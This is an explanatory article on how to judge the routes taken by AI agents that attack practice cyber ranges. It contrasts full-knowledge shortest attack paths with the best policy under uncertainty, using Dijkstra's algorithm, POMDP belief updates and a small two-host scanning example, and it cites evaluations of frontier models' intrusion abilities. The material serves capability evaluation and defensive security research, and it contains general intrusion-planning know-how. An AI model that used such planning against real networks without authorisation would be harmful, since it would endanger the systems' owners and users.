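# Judging an AI intruder's route: full-knowledge shortest paths versus the best policy under uncertainty

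## Attack graphs, hidden networks and a small example

A cyber range is an isolated practice network that someone can attack without harming anyone. Universities and government institutes now use cyber ranges to test how far an AI agent gets when told to break in. The agent is a language model running in a loop. It picks a command, a program runs it on the network, and the model reads the output before picking the next command.

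Measuring how far the agent got is fairly easy. Judging its route is harder, because the evaluator needs another route to compare it with. The natural candidate is the shortest route from the starting point to the target, which an evaluator who built the network can work out. The agent could not, because it started with only an address and a goal and had to discover the rest through its own actions. When its route is longer than the shortest one, the excess may therefore come from poor choices, missing information or bad luck.

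### What the agent is up against

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, describe eight ranges that resemble company networks and contain 156 internal hosts (machines) in total. An intruder usually starts outside such a network, looks for exposed services and breaks into one. This gives it a foothold, which is control of a first machine from which it can reach others. It then gathers information and spreads from host to host. On these ranges, an agent has 500 steps and two hours to take over as many hosts as it can.

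The evaluators choose how much to tell the agent at the start: only the address of the entry point, the address and the network layout, or both of these and the specific weaknesses. The evaluators know which hosts matter. Of the 156 hosts, 43 lie on an attack chain and 113 are decoys; in one range of 18 hosts, the chain has three. The best performer, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 31.7% of these tasks with the address alone and 46.3% with more concrete hints. The model and the networks were the same in both cases, so the difference presumably comes from the extra information.

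Liu and colleagues found that agents in failed runs took many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness. They attributed this to poor prioritisation, since an experienced human tester would rank hosts by how exposed they are and what they are likely to lead to. That may well be right, but even an agent with good judgement has to use some steps to find out which hosts are decoys if it cannot tell at the start. A count of wasted steps includes these unavoidable steps as well as those caused by poor judgement.

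The problem grows as agents improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, that Anthropic model was the first to complete the simulation, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Once several agents can finish, the number of completed steps no longer distinguishes their successful runs, so the evaluator has to compare the resources each one used.

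Agents keep their own record of the network. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes how an agent samples its target, writes down what it finds, usually as plain text, and feeds that text back to the model at later steps. This record can be wrong as well as incomplete. Tools return misleading output, a failed attack can crash a server or lock an account, and the agent may hold an assumption for a long time before anything contradicts it.

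### The evaluator's map

An attack graph maps the steps an intruder could take through a network. Each node is a stage of the intrusion, typically defined by which machines the intruder controls and with what privileges. Each edge is a step that gives the intruder new access, weighted by the effort it takes. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed using software to generate these graphs from three inputs. A library of attack templates lists generic steps and their preconditions, a configuration file records how the network is connected and what each machine runs, and an attacker profile lists the assumed intruder's skills and tools. The software matches the templates against the other two inputs and keeps the steps that are possible. Any path through the graph is a possible attack, and a shorter path takes less effort. Because the weights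 are only estimates, Phillips and Swiler wanted analysts to examine all the near-shortest paths instead of relying on the shortest one.

The term "attack graph" has since taken on more than one meaning. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, calls it "heavily overloaded" because some authors use it for the list of available attack steps and others for the full set of situations those steps can produce. A simple version is enough for an intruder with one target. Its nodes are hosts, and each edge is a hop from a host the intruder already controls to a new one.

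Every version of the graph depends on the configuration file. Phillips and Swiler expected the network's owner to supply it, perhaps through a small program on each machine that would send details to a central server. The builder of a cyber range already has this insider knowledge, having installed the hosts and planted the flaws. Schwartz (2018), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, objects that such complete knowledge is unrealistic for an attacker. This is a strong objection to using the graph to score an agent, because the score then penalizes the agent for not knowing things it had no way to know. The objection matters little when a defender uses the graph to find a network's weakest points, since defenders have good reason to plan for a well-informed enemy.

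### Attempts, scans, costs and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from penetration testing, in which a network's owner authorises people to attack it to find its weaknesses. Sarraute notes in *Automated Attack Planning* (2013) that these testers use basically the same tools and methods as unauthorised attackers. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could take advantage of, and an exploit is the software, data or sequence of commands that does this.

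An exploit attempt is one try at using one exploit against one host. If it works, the intruder controls that host. If it fails, the intruder gains only information, though that can be useful. A scan only gathers information, such as which operating system a host runs, and normally leaves the host unchanged. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, argue against scanning everything before planning, because it takes time, generates network traffic and still leaves some uncertainty, as scans are imperfect. In their view, an attacker should scan only when the result bears on an exploit it intends to attempt.

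Cost is whatever the intruder uses up by acting. Sarraute and colleagues add together an action's duration and its risk of detection. AISI notes that detection carries no penalty on its ranges, and the natural measure of cost there is the number of tokens (units of text) that the model processes. Whether cost includes the chance of failure matters a good deal for scoring. The commercial planning tool that Hoffmann describes combines an exploit's running time and a statistic on how often it works into a single number. Schwartz's simulator keeps cost and success rate separate, so one exploit might cost 3 and work 80% of the time while another costs 1 and works 20% of the time. An evaluator needs them separate, because a combined number doesn't show whether an agent's high cost came from a slow step or from repeated failures.

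An intruder with perfect knowledge needs only a route, which is a fixed list of steps, but an intruder without it needs a policy, which is a rule that chooses the next action from everything observed so far. Sarraute and colleagues give a small example with two exploits, both of which fail if the target has a certain protection switched on. Success earns 100 points and every action subtracts 10. At one point in the example, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so trying it gains a net 10 points on average. If the attacker has already tried the first exploit and failed, however, the protection is probably on. The second exploit's chance then drops to about 5%, and trying it would lose 5 points on average. Under the best policy, the attacker gives up at that point. A fixed list of steps can't make the second attempt depend on whether the first one failed.

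### From known networks to uncertain attackers

Researchers knew of both approaches from the start. When Phillips and Swiler presented their graphs in 1998, they discussed a rival model by Dacier and colleagues, which covered every sequence of probes open to a "non-omniscient attacker" and estimated the average effort needed. Experiments by Ortalo and colleagues had favoured that average over the single shortest path as a measure of security, but the team could not always compute it even on fairly small graphs. Phillips and Swiler defended near-shortest paths partly because they are much faster to compute. From 2010 Core Security sold a testing tool with an automatic attack planner that took the network and the configuration of every machine as known. Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013), in *Attack Planning in the Real World*, had first presented its model at a workshop in 2010.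 In practice nobody could keep track of every machine, so the tool scanned extensively beforehand and gave the planner the most plausible configuration. Work on the attacker's uncertainty overlapped with this. *Automated planning for remote penetration testing* (2009) had already planned tests without prior knowledge of the network, using techniques from partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard model of acting in stages when the true state is hidden. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2011), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, made information gathering part of the attack itself, but in 2012 they found that they could solve the full model only for one machine at a time. By 2015 Hoffmann could arrange the whole field on a scale from the shortest path through a known graph to the hidden-network model.

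### The example network

A network with two intermediate hosts is enough to show where the two ends of that scale disagree. An agent has a foothold and wants to reach a target. It can get there through host A or through host B, and exactly one of the two has the flaw that lets it pass. The probability that the flaw is in A is 0.7, and the probability that it is in B is 0.3. The agent has three kinds of action:

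| Action | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 1 | Reveals which host has the flaw; gives no access |
| Exploit attempt on A or on B | 4 | Gives control of the host if it has the flaw; otherwise fails |
| Final hop from a controlled host to the target | 2 | Always works |

The agent continues until it reaches the target, and its total cost is the sum of the costs along the way. It knows the table and the two probabilities. The only thing it doesn't know is the location of the flaw, which the evaluator fixes before the run starts and does not change. *NASimJax* (2026), a framework for training penetration-testing agents in simulation, works in a similar way on a larger scale. It draws new network details for each run, keeps them fixed until the run ends, and searches for the policy with the best average result over the draws.

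Some of the rules are simplifications. The scan never errs, and an attempt always succeeds on the host with the flaw and always fails on the other, so there is no point in repeating one. Hoffmann considers the assumption about attempts benign for real exploits, whose outcome mostly depends on how the target is set up, although there are exceptions. It also means that the agent learns as much from a failed attempt as from a scan, because if the attempt on A fails, the flaw must be in B.

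The evaluator's attack graph for any one run has two edges, one of weight 4 from the foothold to whichever host has the flaw and one of weight 2 from that host to the target. The other host has no edge because it offers no way in, and the scan has none because it gives no new access. The agent does not know which of the two possible graphs it is in.

The agent can scan first or try A at once. Scanning always adds 1 to the length of its route, but it removes the risk of adding 4 by trying A when the flaw is elsewhere. Trying A at once skips the scan and usually works. An evaluator with the map will find that an agent that scans has always taken longer than the shortest route, wherever the flaw was. An agent that goes straight for A will match the shortest route in 70% of networks and exceed it in the other 30%, even though it made the same decision on the same information each time. The evaluator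 has to decide what score each choice deserves, and whether the score for trying A should depend on where the flaw turned out to be.

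## The shortest route computed with full knowledge

The hindsight-optimal route is the shortest route from the foothold to the target, computed with full knowledge of the network. To find it, an evaluator needs only the attack graph, a weight for each edge and a standard shortest-path algorithm.

The algorithm is barely needed for the example network, because the only route runs through whichever host has the flaw. The length of that route is always 4 + 2 = 6.

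### Dijkstra's algorithm on a small graph

When a network has several open routes, finding the shortest one takes a systematic search. The usual method is Dijkstra's algorithm, devised by Edsger Dijkstra in 1956, which works outwards from the start and always extends the route with the lowest total weight so far. It requires that no edge has a negative weight. The next example is a new network with three intermediate hosts, C, D and E. The last column of the table is used only in a later comparison.

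| Hop | Minutes | Chance that the defender notices |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold to C | 4 | 30% |
| Foothold to D | 1 | 10% |
| D to C | 2 | 10% |
| D to E | 5 | 20% |
| C to target | 5 | 10% |
| E to target | 1 | 20% |

The algorithm records the shortest time found so far to each host. From the foothold, it reaches C in 4 minutes and D in 1. The time for D is final, because any other route there would start with the hop to C, which already takes longer. From D, it reaches C in 1 + 2 = 3 minutes, which replaces the 4, and E in 6. C is now the closest unexplored host, and from C the algorithm reaches the target in 8 minutes. E is still closer than the target, so the algorithm explores E next and reaches the target in 7 minutes, which replaces the 8. No unexplored host is now closer than the target, so the shortest route takes 7 minutes.

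Each time the algorithm finds a shorter route to a host, it records the previous host on that route. Following these records back from the target leads to E, then D, then the foothold, so the shortest route is foothold, D, E, target.

Computing the shortest route is quick even for thousands of hosts, provided that each node of the graph is one host. But an intruder's full situation is the set of machines it controls, and 20 hosts allow more than a million such sets. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues quote a 2005 review which found that most attack-graph algorithms had only handled networks of fewer than 20 hosts. Using one node per host instead of one per set requires some assumptions.

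### The Core Security model

The planner that Core Security sold from 2010 relies on such assumptions, which Hoffmann, who advised on the product, describes. Each action in its model is one exploit launched from one host against another. Its preconditions are that the intruder controls the first host, the first host can connect to the second, and the second has the configuration the exploit needs. Its effects are that the intruder controls the second host and a running total called "time" increases. A planner (a general-purpose program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal) looks for one with a low total.

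Hoffmann finds five simplifying assumptions in this model:

- The planner knows which hosts can connect to which.
- The planner knows how every host is set up.
- The intruder's actions change neither of these things.
- The intruder never loses access once it has gained it.
- Every action is one hop, from a host the intruder controls to a new one.

When there is a single target host, finding the best plan under these assumptions is a shortest-path problem. Connections and configurations are known and fixed, so software can check them once and discard every exploit that would not work. Each remaining exploit requires only control of one host and its only effect is control of another, so it is an edge between the two. If several exploits cover the same hop, only the lowest-weight one matters. Each hop depends on control of just one earlier host, and the intruder cannot lose that control, so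 a plan with no wasted actions is a single chain from the foothold to the target.

The reduction fails if a hop needs two things at once, such as a password from one host and a connection from another, because the optimal plan then has two branches and no single path describes it. The plan also branches when there are several target hosts. Hoffmann notes that the task then becomes a Steiner tree problem (connecting a set of points using links with the lowest total weight), which is much harder when the number of targets isn't fixed.

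He objects to some of the five assumptions more than others. The first two are clearly unrealistic for an outside attacker. He considers the assumption of a fixed network harmless, because intruders rarely reconfigure a host to make another exploit possible, and a modeller can represent a reconfigured host as an extra host. Permanent access is a common assumption in security models, though it leaves out the case where the defender notices the attack and ends it.

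Core Security used a general planner, which seems more than a shortest-path problem needs. Hoffmann explains that an existing planner saved development time, left room for more complicated actions and could supply several plans for a human to look at. He adds that optimality relative to such a crude model is "relevant, but not reliable, in practice". Lucangeli Obes and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and their fastest setup produced one for a network of 480 machines in 25 seconds. An evaluator who borrows such a planner should therefore check that it guarantees an optimal plan, because otherwise the route used as the optimum may only be the first decent one the planner found.

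The "time" total may also include more than time. In the model Lucangeli Obes and colleagues published, the number was an exploit's average running time in the company's tests. Hoffmann later wrote that it also incorporated the exploit's success statistic, which the tool did not use as a probability. Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes (2013) report in *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* that, as of July 2011, the company's Insight product considered running time but not the chance of success. The success statistic may have been added later, or the accounts may describe different products. Hoffmann calls the product Core Impact, while Torralba and Croitoru call it Core Insight in their *AI Planning* lecture slides.

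With either version of the cost, the planner treats every exploit as certain to work. Blending gives an unreliable exploit a higher cost, so the planner tends to avoid it, but the plan still includes no steps to take after a failure. The blended total also has no unit, so an evaluator can't compare it with the minutes or commands in an agent's log.

### What the number is good for

If the graph includes every possible hop at the lowest weight anyone could achieve, the total weight of the hindsight-optimal route is a lower bound for any successful run. Any run that reaches the target contains an unbroken chain of successful hops from the foothold. That chain is a path through the graph, so its total weight can't be lower than that of the shortest path. Scans, failed attempts and detours only add to the run's total. In the example network, an agent that scans first has a total of 7, and an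 agent that tries A first has a total of 6 or 10. An evaluator can safely say that the agent with a total of 7 could have saved at most 1.

The shortest path is a floor only if the effort for each step is fixed. In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche instead treat that effort as random, with a known average. They find that an attacker who keeps every untried attack in mind never needs more effort on average than the shortest path requires. Suppose there are two separate routes of two steps each, and every step takes an average effort of 1. The shortest path takes an average effort of 2, but their formula gives this attacker an average of 1.25, because it works as though the attacker pursued every open attack at once and effort counted only until one succeeded. An agent that runs attempts in parallel could also beat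 the shortest path's average if the evaluator measures elapsed time.

The number also describes the threat from someone who already knows the network, such as a hostile administrator or an intruder returning after an earlier break-in. Ortalo and colleagues doubt that such a person exists. In their graphs each node is a set of user privileges, and they argue that an attacker would need all of those privileges to map the whole graph, by which point the map would be useless. This seems too strong, because a former administrator may remember the layout after losing access, and an intruder may have stolen the documentation.

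Defenders can use full-knowledge routes without assuming that any particular attacker knows them, because closing a route removes a weakness even if no current attacker has discovered it. Phillips and Swiler wanted to use their graphs to answer "what-if" questions, such as how a change to the network's layout would affect its security, or which attacks only a skilled and well-funded intruder could manage. *SPEAR* (2025) describes an automated search for the cheapest set of configuration changes that blocks attack paths while keeping the connections the network's owner needs. To decide which change to explore next, the software generates a set of attack paths and checks how many would remain after each change.

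Exercise designers also use routes computed with full knowledge. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates attack routes for exercises in which human defenders practise. Experts had needed up to 30 person-months to work out two attack routes by hand for one three-day exercise. The designers control the machines, so their software can inspect each host and test exploits in advance. The defenders need a route that works, whether or not an attacker new to the network could have found it.

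### Routes missing from the graph

All of this assumes that the graph is right. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, checked one such tool against human attackers. They scanned 199 machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations for vulnerabilities and gave the results to MulVAL, a program that generates attack graphs. Two teams then spent two days trying to break in. The teams compromised 29% of the hosts that the graph marked as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for hosts that it marked as possible.

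Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame the scanner's errors and the way MulVAL interpreted its findings. A range builder should do better because it knows which flaws it planted, but ordinary software also has many flaws that the builder didn't plant and doesn't know about.

Suppose the builder of the example network overlooked a direct hop of weight 5 from the foothold to the target. An agent that finds it finishes with a total weight of 5, below the supposed optimum of 6. The sensible response is to add the edge and recompute the optimum, which lowers the reference for every agent that has already run on the network. If no agent finds the hop, nobody learns of the mistake, and every agent looks closer to the best possible result than it was.

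Tung and colleagues' software looks up known vulnerabilities and proposes likely misconfigurations, then tries each candidate exploit individually and adds only those that work to its graph. Every edge has therefore worked at least once, but the graph still omits any exploit that the search missed. An intruder could plausibly match the length of its shortest path, though the true minimum may be lower. A graph built from scanner reports can miss exploits too, and it can also include false alarms, which add hops that don't exist and may produce a "shortest route" that nobody could follow.

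### The choice of cost unit

Even with a complete graph, the shortest route depends on what the evaluator counts. The network with hosts C, D and E has three routes, and each is the best by one measure:

| Route from the foothold | Hops | Minutes | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, target | 2 | 9 | 63% |
| D, C, target | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| D, E, target | 3 | 7 | 58% |

The last column multiplies the chances of escaping notice at each hop, assuming they are independent. Dijkstra's algorithm adds costs instead of multiplying them, so *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives each edge a weight of −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of detection on that edge. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the route with the lowest total weight is also the most likely to go unnoticed. With natural logarithms, the three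 routes have weights of about 0.46, 0.32 and 0.55, and the algorithm picks the one through D and C.

Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes list several other quantities an attacker could minimise, including network traffic, the load on the machines involved and the use of exploits for flaws that aren't yet public, which attackers prefer to save. They chose to minimise expected time because a professional test usually has a fixed time limit, and faster exploits let the tester try more of them. An evaluator of AI agents might count commands or tokens instead. The number of commands can differ a lot from the number of hops, because a single hop may take one command or fifty.

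An agent that tries to stay unnoticed will sensibly take the eight-minute route, but an evaluator who counts minutes will mark it down. Evaluators can avoid this by telling the agent beforehand which quantity to minimize and using the same quantity to compute the reference route.

Routes measured in the same unit may still tie. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) studies networks in which hops are available only at certain times. In one example, two routes visit the same accounts and machines and both reach the target at time 7, but the attacker makes the second hop at time 2 on one route and at time 5 on the other. The work counts the route with the earlier second hop as worse for the defender.

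### A route no newcomer could choose

Even with a complete graph and a well-chosen unit, the hindsight-optimal route may not be one the agent could have decided to take. In the example, trying a host straight away costs 6 only if that host has the flaw, and scanning first always costs more than 6. No rule the agent can follow costs 6 in both networks, so every rule has an average cost above 6, however well the agent reasons. If the evaluator scores the agent by dividing the shortest cost by the actual cost, the agent can't achieve a perfect average.

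*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) points out that classical planning requires a complete description of the target before planning starts. Its system, CheckMate, instead starts from what the agent already knows and uses a language model to work out the effects of actions as the attack proceeds. The quality of each plan is therefore limited by what the agent knows at that point.

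Tung and colleagues tested two AI agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, on an exercise network to which the team had full access. Both agents mapped hosts and services but got stuck before they could spread through the network. To find out why, the team compared the agents' decisions with those a skilled human would typically have made with the same information, rather than with a full-knowledge route. One agent, for example, ruled out an exploit because the software version didn't match, although a human would probably have tried it. The comparison relies on the team's own view of what experts do, but it faults the agents only for choices they could have made better with what they knew.

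## The best policy for an agent that must discover the network

Every policy in the example network has an average cost above 6. The lowest of these averages is a fairer standard than the cost of the hindsight-optimal route. This information-relative optimum is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve using only what the agent can observe. The expected cost is the average over the networks the agent might be facing, weighted by their probabilities.

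To compute this number, an evaluator has to model both what the network contains and what the agent doesn't know about it. The POMDP represents both, but many researchers avoid it. Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, note that most work on training penetration-testing agents by trial and error still lets the agent see the full state of the network.

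### The parts of the model

A POMDP consists of hidden states, actions, probabilities for what each action changes, probabilities for what the agent then observes, and a cost for each action. The agent also needs an initial belief, a probability for each state before it acts.

The state is everything about the network that affects the attack at a given moment. In Sarraute and colleagues' model, it records whether the attacker controls each machine, can reach it, or can't reach it yet. For each machine the attacker doesn't control, it also includes a configuration that the attacker can't see. Their small example has one target machine with two programs, each of which may be absent, present but safe, or vulnerable, and a protection that is on or off. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. Two more states, one for a machine under the attacker's control and one for an abandoned attack, bring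 the total to 20.

The actions are scans, exploits and giving up. The transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action turns one state into another, are all 0 or 1 in this model because the configuration determines whether an exploit works. A successful exploit gives the attacker control of the machine. Most failed exploits change nothing, though a few crash the target. The configuration normally stays the same throughout. In the simulator that Simon and colleagues use, for example, an agent's actions can change only whether a host has been discovered, is reachable or has been compromised, and what level of access the agent has there.

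The observation probabilities describe what the agent is likely to see after each action. After an exploit, the agent sees whether it worked. A scan often only narrows the possibilities. For example, Hoffmann describes a scan that returns the same answer for two different operating systems.

Sarraute and colleagues treat costs as negative rewards and look for the policy with the highest expected total reward. When every run ends at the same target, it is simpler to look for the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

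Their initial belief starts from what the attacker knew at the last test and accounts for the chance that someone has updated each program since. If the protection was off 30 days ago, there is a more than 70% chance that it is now on. This works for a company that tests its own network regularly. For attackers in general, Hoffmann says that how to obtain the initial belief is "still wide open".

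The example network has a much smaller model:

| Part | In the example network |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | Whether the flaw is in A or in B, together with the hosts the agent controls |
| Actions | Scan, attempt on A, attempt on B, final hop |
| Transitions | An attempt on the host with the flaw gives control of it; a failed attempt and a scan change nothing |
| Observations | The scan's answer; whether an attempt worked |
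| Costs | 1 for the scan, 4 for an attempt, 2 for the final hop |
| Initial belief | 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B |

The probabilities describe only the agent's ignorance, because nothing random happens once the run has started.

### Updating the belief

After each action, the agent combines what it believed before with what it has just observed. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the formula:

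*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the probability the agent gave to state *s* before acting, *a* is its action and *o* is what it then observed. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that the action changes state *s* to *s′*, and Σₛ means a sum over every possible *s*. *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) is the probability of observing *o* if the action leads to *s′*. Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*) is the overall probability of observing *o*, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities *b′*(*s′*) add up to 1.

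The sum predicts the network's state after the action, and *O* then corrects the prediction using the observation. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm left out the prediction, an omission that produces wrong beliefs whenever an action can change the state.

Suppose the agent in the example network tries A and fails. That failure is impossible if the flaw is in A and certain if it is in B, so the agent's belief changes from 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B to 0 for A and 1 for B. When the state fully determines every outcome, as it does here, updating the belief means ruling out the states that the observation contradicts and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

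Ruling out configurations in the same way explains why, in Sarraute and colleagues' example, the first exploit's failure lowers the second exploit's chance of success from about 20% to about 5%. Before the first attempt, 12 configurations are possible, and the second exploit would work in two of them. The failure rules out three configurations, including one of those two.

Unreliable observations shift the probabilities without eliminating any state. In the practice network that Chattopadhayay and Halder use, a scan misses a vulnerable host 15% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. With these error rates, a scan of A in the example network would flag A with probability 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.625. If it did, the agent's belief that the flaw is in A would rise from 70% to 0.595 ÷ 0.625, or about 95%. If it didn't, the belief would fall to 28%.

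Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief contains everything useful in the agent's history. In the example, an agent that scanned and found the flaw in B is in the same position as one that tried A and failed. Both know where the flaw is and need another 6 to reach the target. The first has already spent 1 and the second 4, which neither can recover.

An agent built on a language model may not treat these two positions alike. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that such an agent chooses its action from a text record, and two records can support the same belief but differ in order, length or wording. They therefore use a separate program to compute the belief and give the language model only the resulting probabilities. They report better results with this system, but the evidence is thin because, to save money, they used 40 runs per setting instead of the planned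 300 and tested only two of the six planned alternatives for comparison.

### The lowest expected cost

With the belief in hand, the agent has to choose an action. The best choice depends on what the action costs now and on what the agent will still have to spend afterwards, which in turn depends on what it observes. The Bellman equation expresses this. The version for problems that end at a goal, which *Lazy Heuristic Search for Solving POMDPs with Expensive-to-Compute Belief Transitions* (2025) sets out, amounts to this:

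*V*(*b*) = minₐ [ *c*(*b*, *a*) + Σₒ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*) *V*(*b′*) ]

*V*(*b*) is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from belief *b*, and minₐ means the smallest value over all available actions. The immediate cost *c*(*b*, *a*) is the action's average cost over the states the agent might be in. The sum runs over everything the agent might observe, and *b′* is the belief that the update formula gives after each observation. *V* is 0 once the agent is certain it has reached the goal.

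The information-relative optimum is the value of *V* at the initial belief. Under the best policy, the agent always chooses the action that minimizes the bracketed expression at its current belief.

The entire benefit of a scan is in the second term, because a scan incurs a penalty now and can only reduce later penalties. Chattopadhayay and Halder overlook this in the part of their prompt they quote, where they instruct the language model to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. In their practice network, the penalty is 0.5 for scanning and 0.1 for waiting, so a model that followed the instruction exactly would never scan, however accurate its belief.

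### Solving the example network

It is easiest to work backwards from the target. An agent that controls the host with the flaw needs only the final hop, which costs 2. An agent that knows where the flaw is but has no control yet needs an attempt and the final hop, which cost 6. At the start, the agent has three sensible options:

| First action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 1 + 6 | 7 |
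| Try A | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 | 7.2 |
| Try B | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 | 8.8 |

The 10 is the total for a failed attempt, then a successful one and the final hop. After any of the three actions, the agent knows which host has the flaw, so only its first action is a real decision. The best policy is to scan, attack the host with the flaw and move on to the target, which gives an information-relative optimum of 7.

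An agent following this policy never takes the route of cost 6 that is best in hindsight. An agent that tries A first often takes that route, but its average cost is 0.2 higher because each failure adds 4.

An agent might instead act as though the most likely state were the true one. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that this is not good enough in general, since a sensible agent accounts for its own uncertainty. Core Security's tool worked this way when it gave its planner only the most plausible configuration. In the example, such an agent would try A, and the loss is small. But if the probability that the flaw is in A were 0.51, trying A would cost 7.96 on average, while scanning first would still cost 7.

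### The 0.75 threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the flaw is in A. Trying A first has an expected cost of 6*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 4*p*, while scanning first always costs 7. Trying A first is therefore better than scanning when *p* is greater than 0.75, and the two are equally good at exactly 0.75. By the same reasoning, trying B first is best when *p* is below 0.25. Between the two thresholds, the agent should scan.

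Each option's expected cost is a straight line when plotted against *p*. Kaelbling and colleagues show that this holds for any fixed plan that specifies what to do after each observation. The optimum follows the lowest line at each belief, so it consists of straight segments, and the best first action changes where two segments meet. In the example, the lines for trying A and trying B cross at *p* = 0.5, where both cost 8. The flat line for scanning lies below that crossing, so the agent should scan when it is most uncertain.

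The threshold is the point at which a scan saves, on average, as much as it takes. A scan takes 1 unit and, with probability 1 − *p*, prevents a wasted attempt on A, which takes 4. It is therefore worthwhile when 4(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. When *p* is 0.7, the scan saves 1.2 units on average, a net saving of 0.2. When *p* is 0.9, it saves only 0.4 on average, which is less than the 1 unit it takes.

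### Scanning as part of the attack

Simon and colleagues describe a typical penetration test as five phases, in which testers first discover hosts, then scan them for weaknesses, and only then start to exploit them. This order is a reasonable way to organise a team's work, but judging an agent by it would assume that scanning should come first, and the threshold shows that this is sometimes a mistake.

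A POMDP has no separate scanning phase. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that it does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. In the example, an attempt on A is as informative as a scan. It costs four times as much, but it has a 70% chance of giving the agent control of a host.

Whether to scan also depends on how accurate the scan is. With the error rates from Chattopadhayay and Halder's practice network, the agent would scan A and then try the host it now believed more likely to be the right one. It would pick the wrong one with probability 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.135. Its expected cost would be 1 + 6 + 4 × 0.135 = 7.54, which is more than the 7.2 for trying A at once. Skipping the scan would therefore be the right decision, even though it is wrong when the scan is perfect.

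In Sarraute and colleagues' model, the attacker's access also limits which scans it can run. A firewall can block scans as well as exploits, and the attacker can use the blocked ones only after gaining control of a machine behind that firewall. It therefore can't finish all its scanning before it breaks in. The useful scans are spread through the attack, and the result of one exploit affects which scans are worth running next.

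In principle, a planner that can mix scans with exploits does at least as well as one that must scan everything first, since it can still choose to scan everything first if that is best. It is less clear how much this freedom saves on a realistic network. When Sarraute and colleagues published the model in 2012, they had not yet compared it with the existing approach of scanning extensively and then following a plan for the most probable configuration, and they called that comparison an important open question.

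An evaluator therefore needs to measure scans and exploits in the same unit. If scans added nothing to the total, the information-relative optimum in the example would fall to 6, the length of the hindsight-optimal route, and no agent would have a reason to skip the scan. This happens when an evaluator counts only exploit attempts.

### The choice of objective

Up to this point, the best policy has been the one with the lowest expected cost. An agent with a fixed budget may want something else, namely the highest chance of reaching the target before the budget runs out. The chances in the example network are:

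| Budget | Scan first | Try A first | Try B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 7 | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a budget of 6, an agent that scans first has 5 left, which isn't enough for both an attempt and the final hop. It should try A instead, even though scanning has the lower average cost. With a budget of 7, scanning first always succeeds, while trying A still works only 70% of the time because a failure leaves 3, too little for another attempt. With a budget of 10, all three policies always succeed, so this objective doesn't distinguish them even though their average costs differ.

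The agent must also keep track of its remaining budget. Hoffmann makes this budget part of the state and allows an action only if the budget covers its cost. Two agents with the same belief but different remaining budgets may therefore need different actions.

Hoffmann considers several objectives for a simulated attacker. Two common ones add up rewards, either over a fixed number of steps or with later rewards counting for less. He doubts that either suits an intrusion. A fixed number of steps makes little sense unless it is large enough to cover every complete run, and an intrusion is too brief for discounting later rewards to seem natural. It is also unclear how a user would set the rewards, and the results depend heavily on their values.

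The best policy can depend heavily on the rewards. In Sarraute and colleagues' small example, the reward is 100 and the exploit cost is 10, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%. In their tests on a larger network, one machine was worth 9,000 for the same exploit cost, so an attempt on it would be worthwhile with a chance of just over 0.1%. With a 5% chance of success, a reasonable attacker would give up in the first case and carry on in the second.

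Hoffmann's first alternative is to name a target and minimize the expected cost of reaching it. This removes the reward, but in a real network the attacker may have no way to reach the target, so he adds a high-cost action for giving up. The attacker has no reason to try the same exploit on the same host twice, so every run ends, either at the target or with the attacker giving up. The expected cost is therefore finite without discounting.

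He sees two disadvantages. First, the cost of giving up is as hard to set as a reward. In the example network, setting it below 7 would make giving up at once the best policy, even though the agent can always reach the target. Second, he doubts that the attacker's minimum expected cost is what security teams most want to know.

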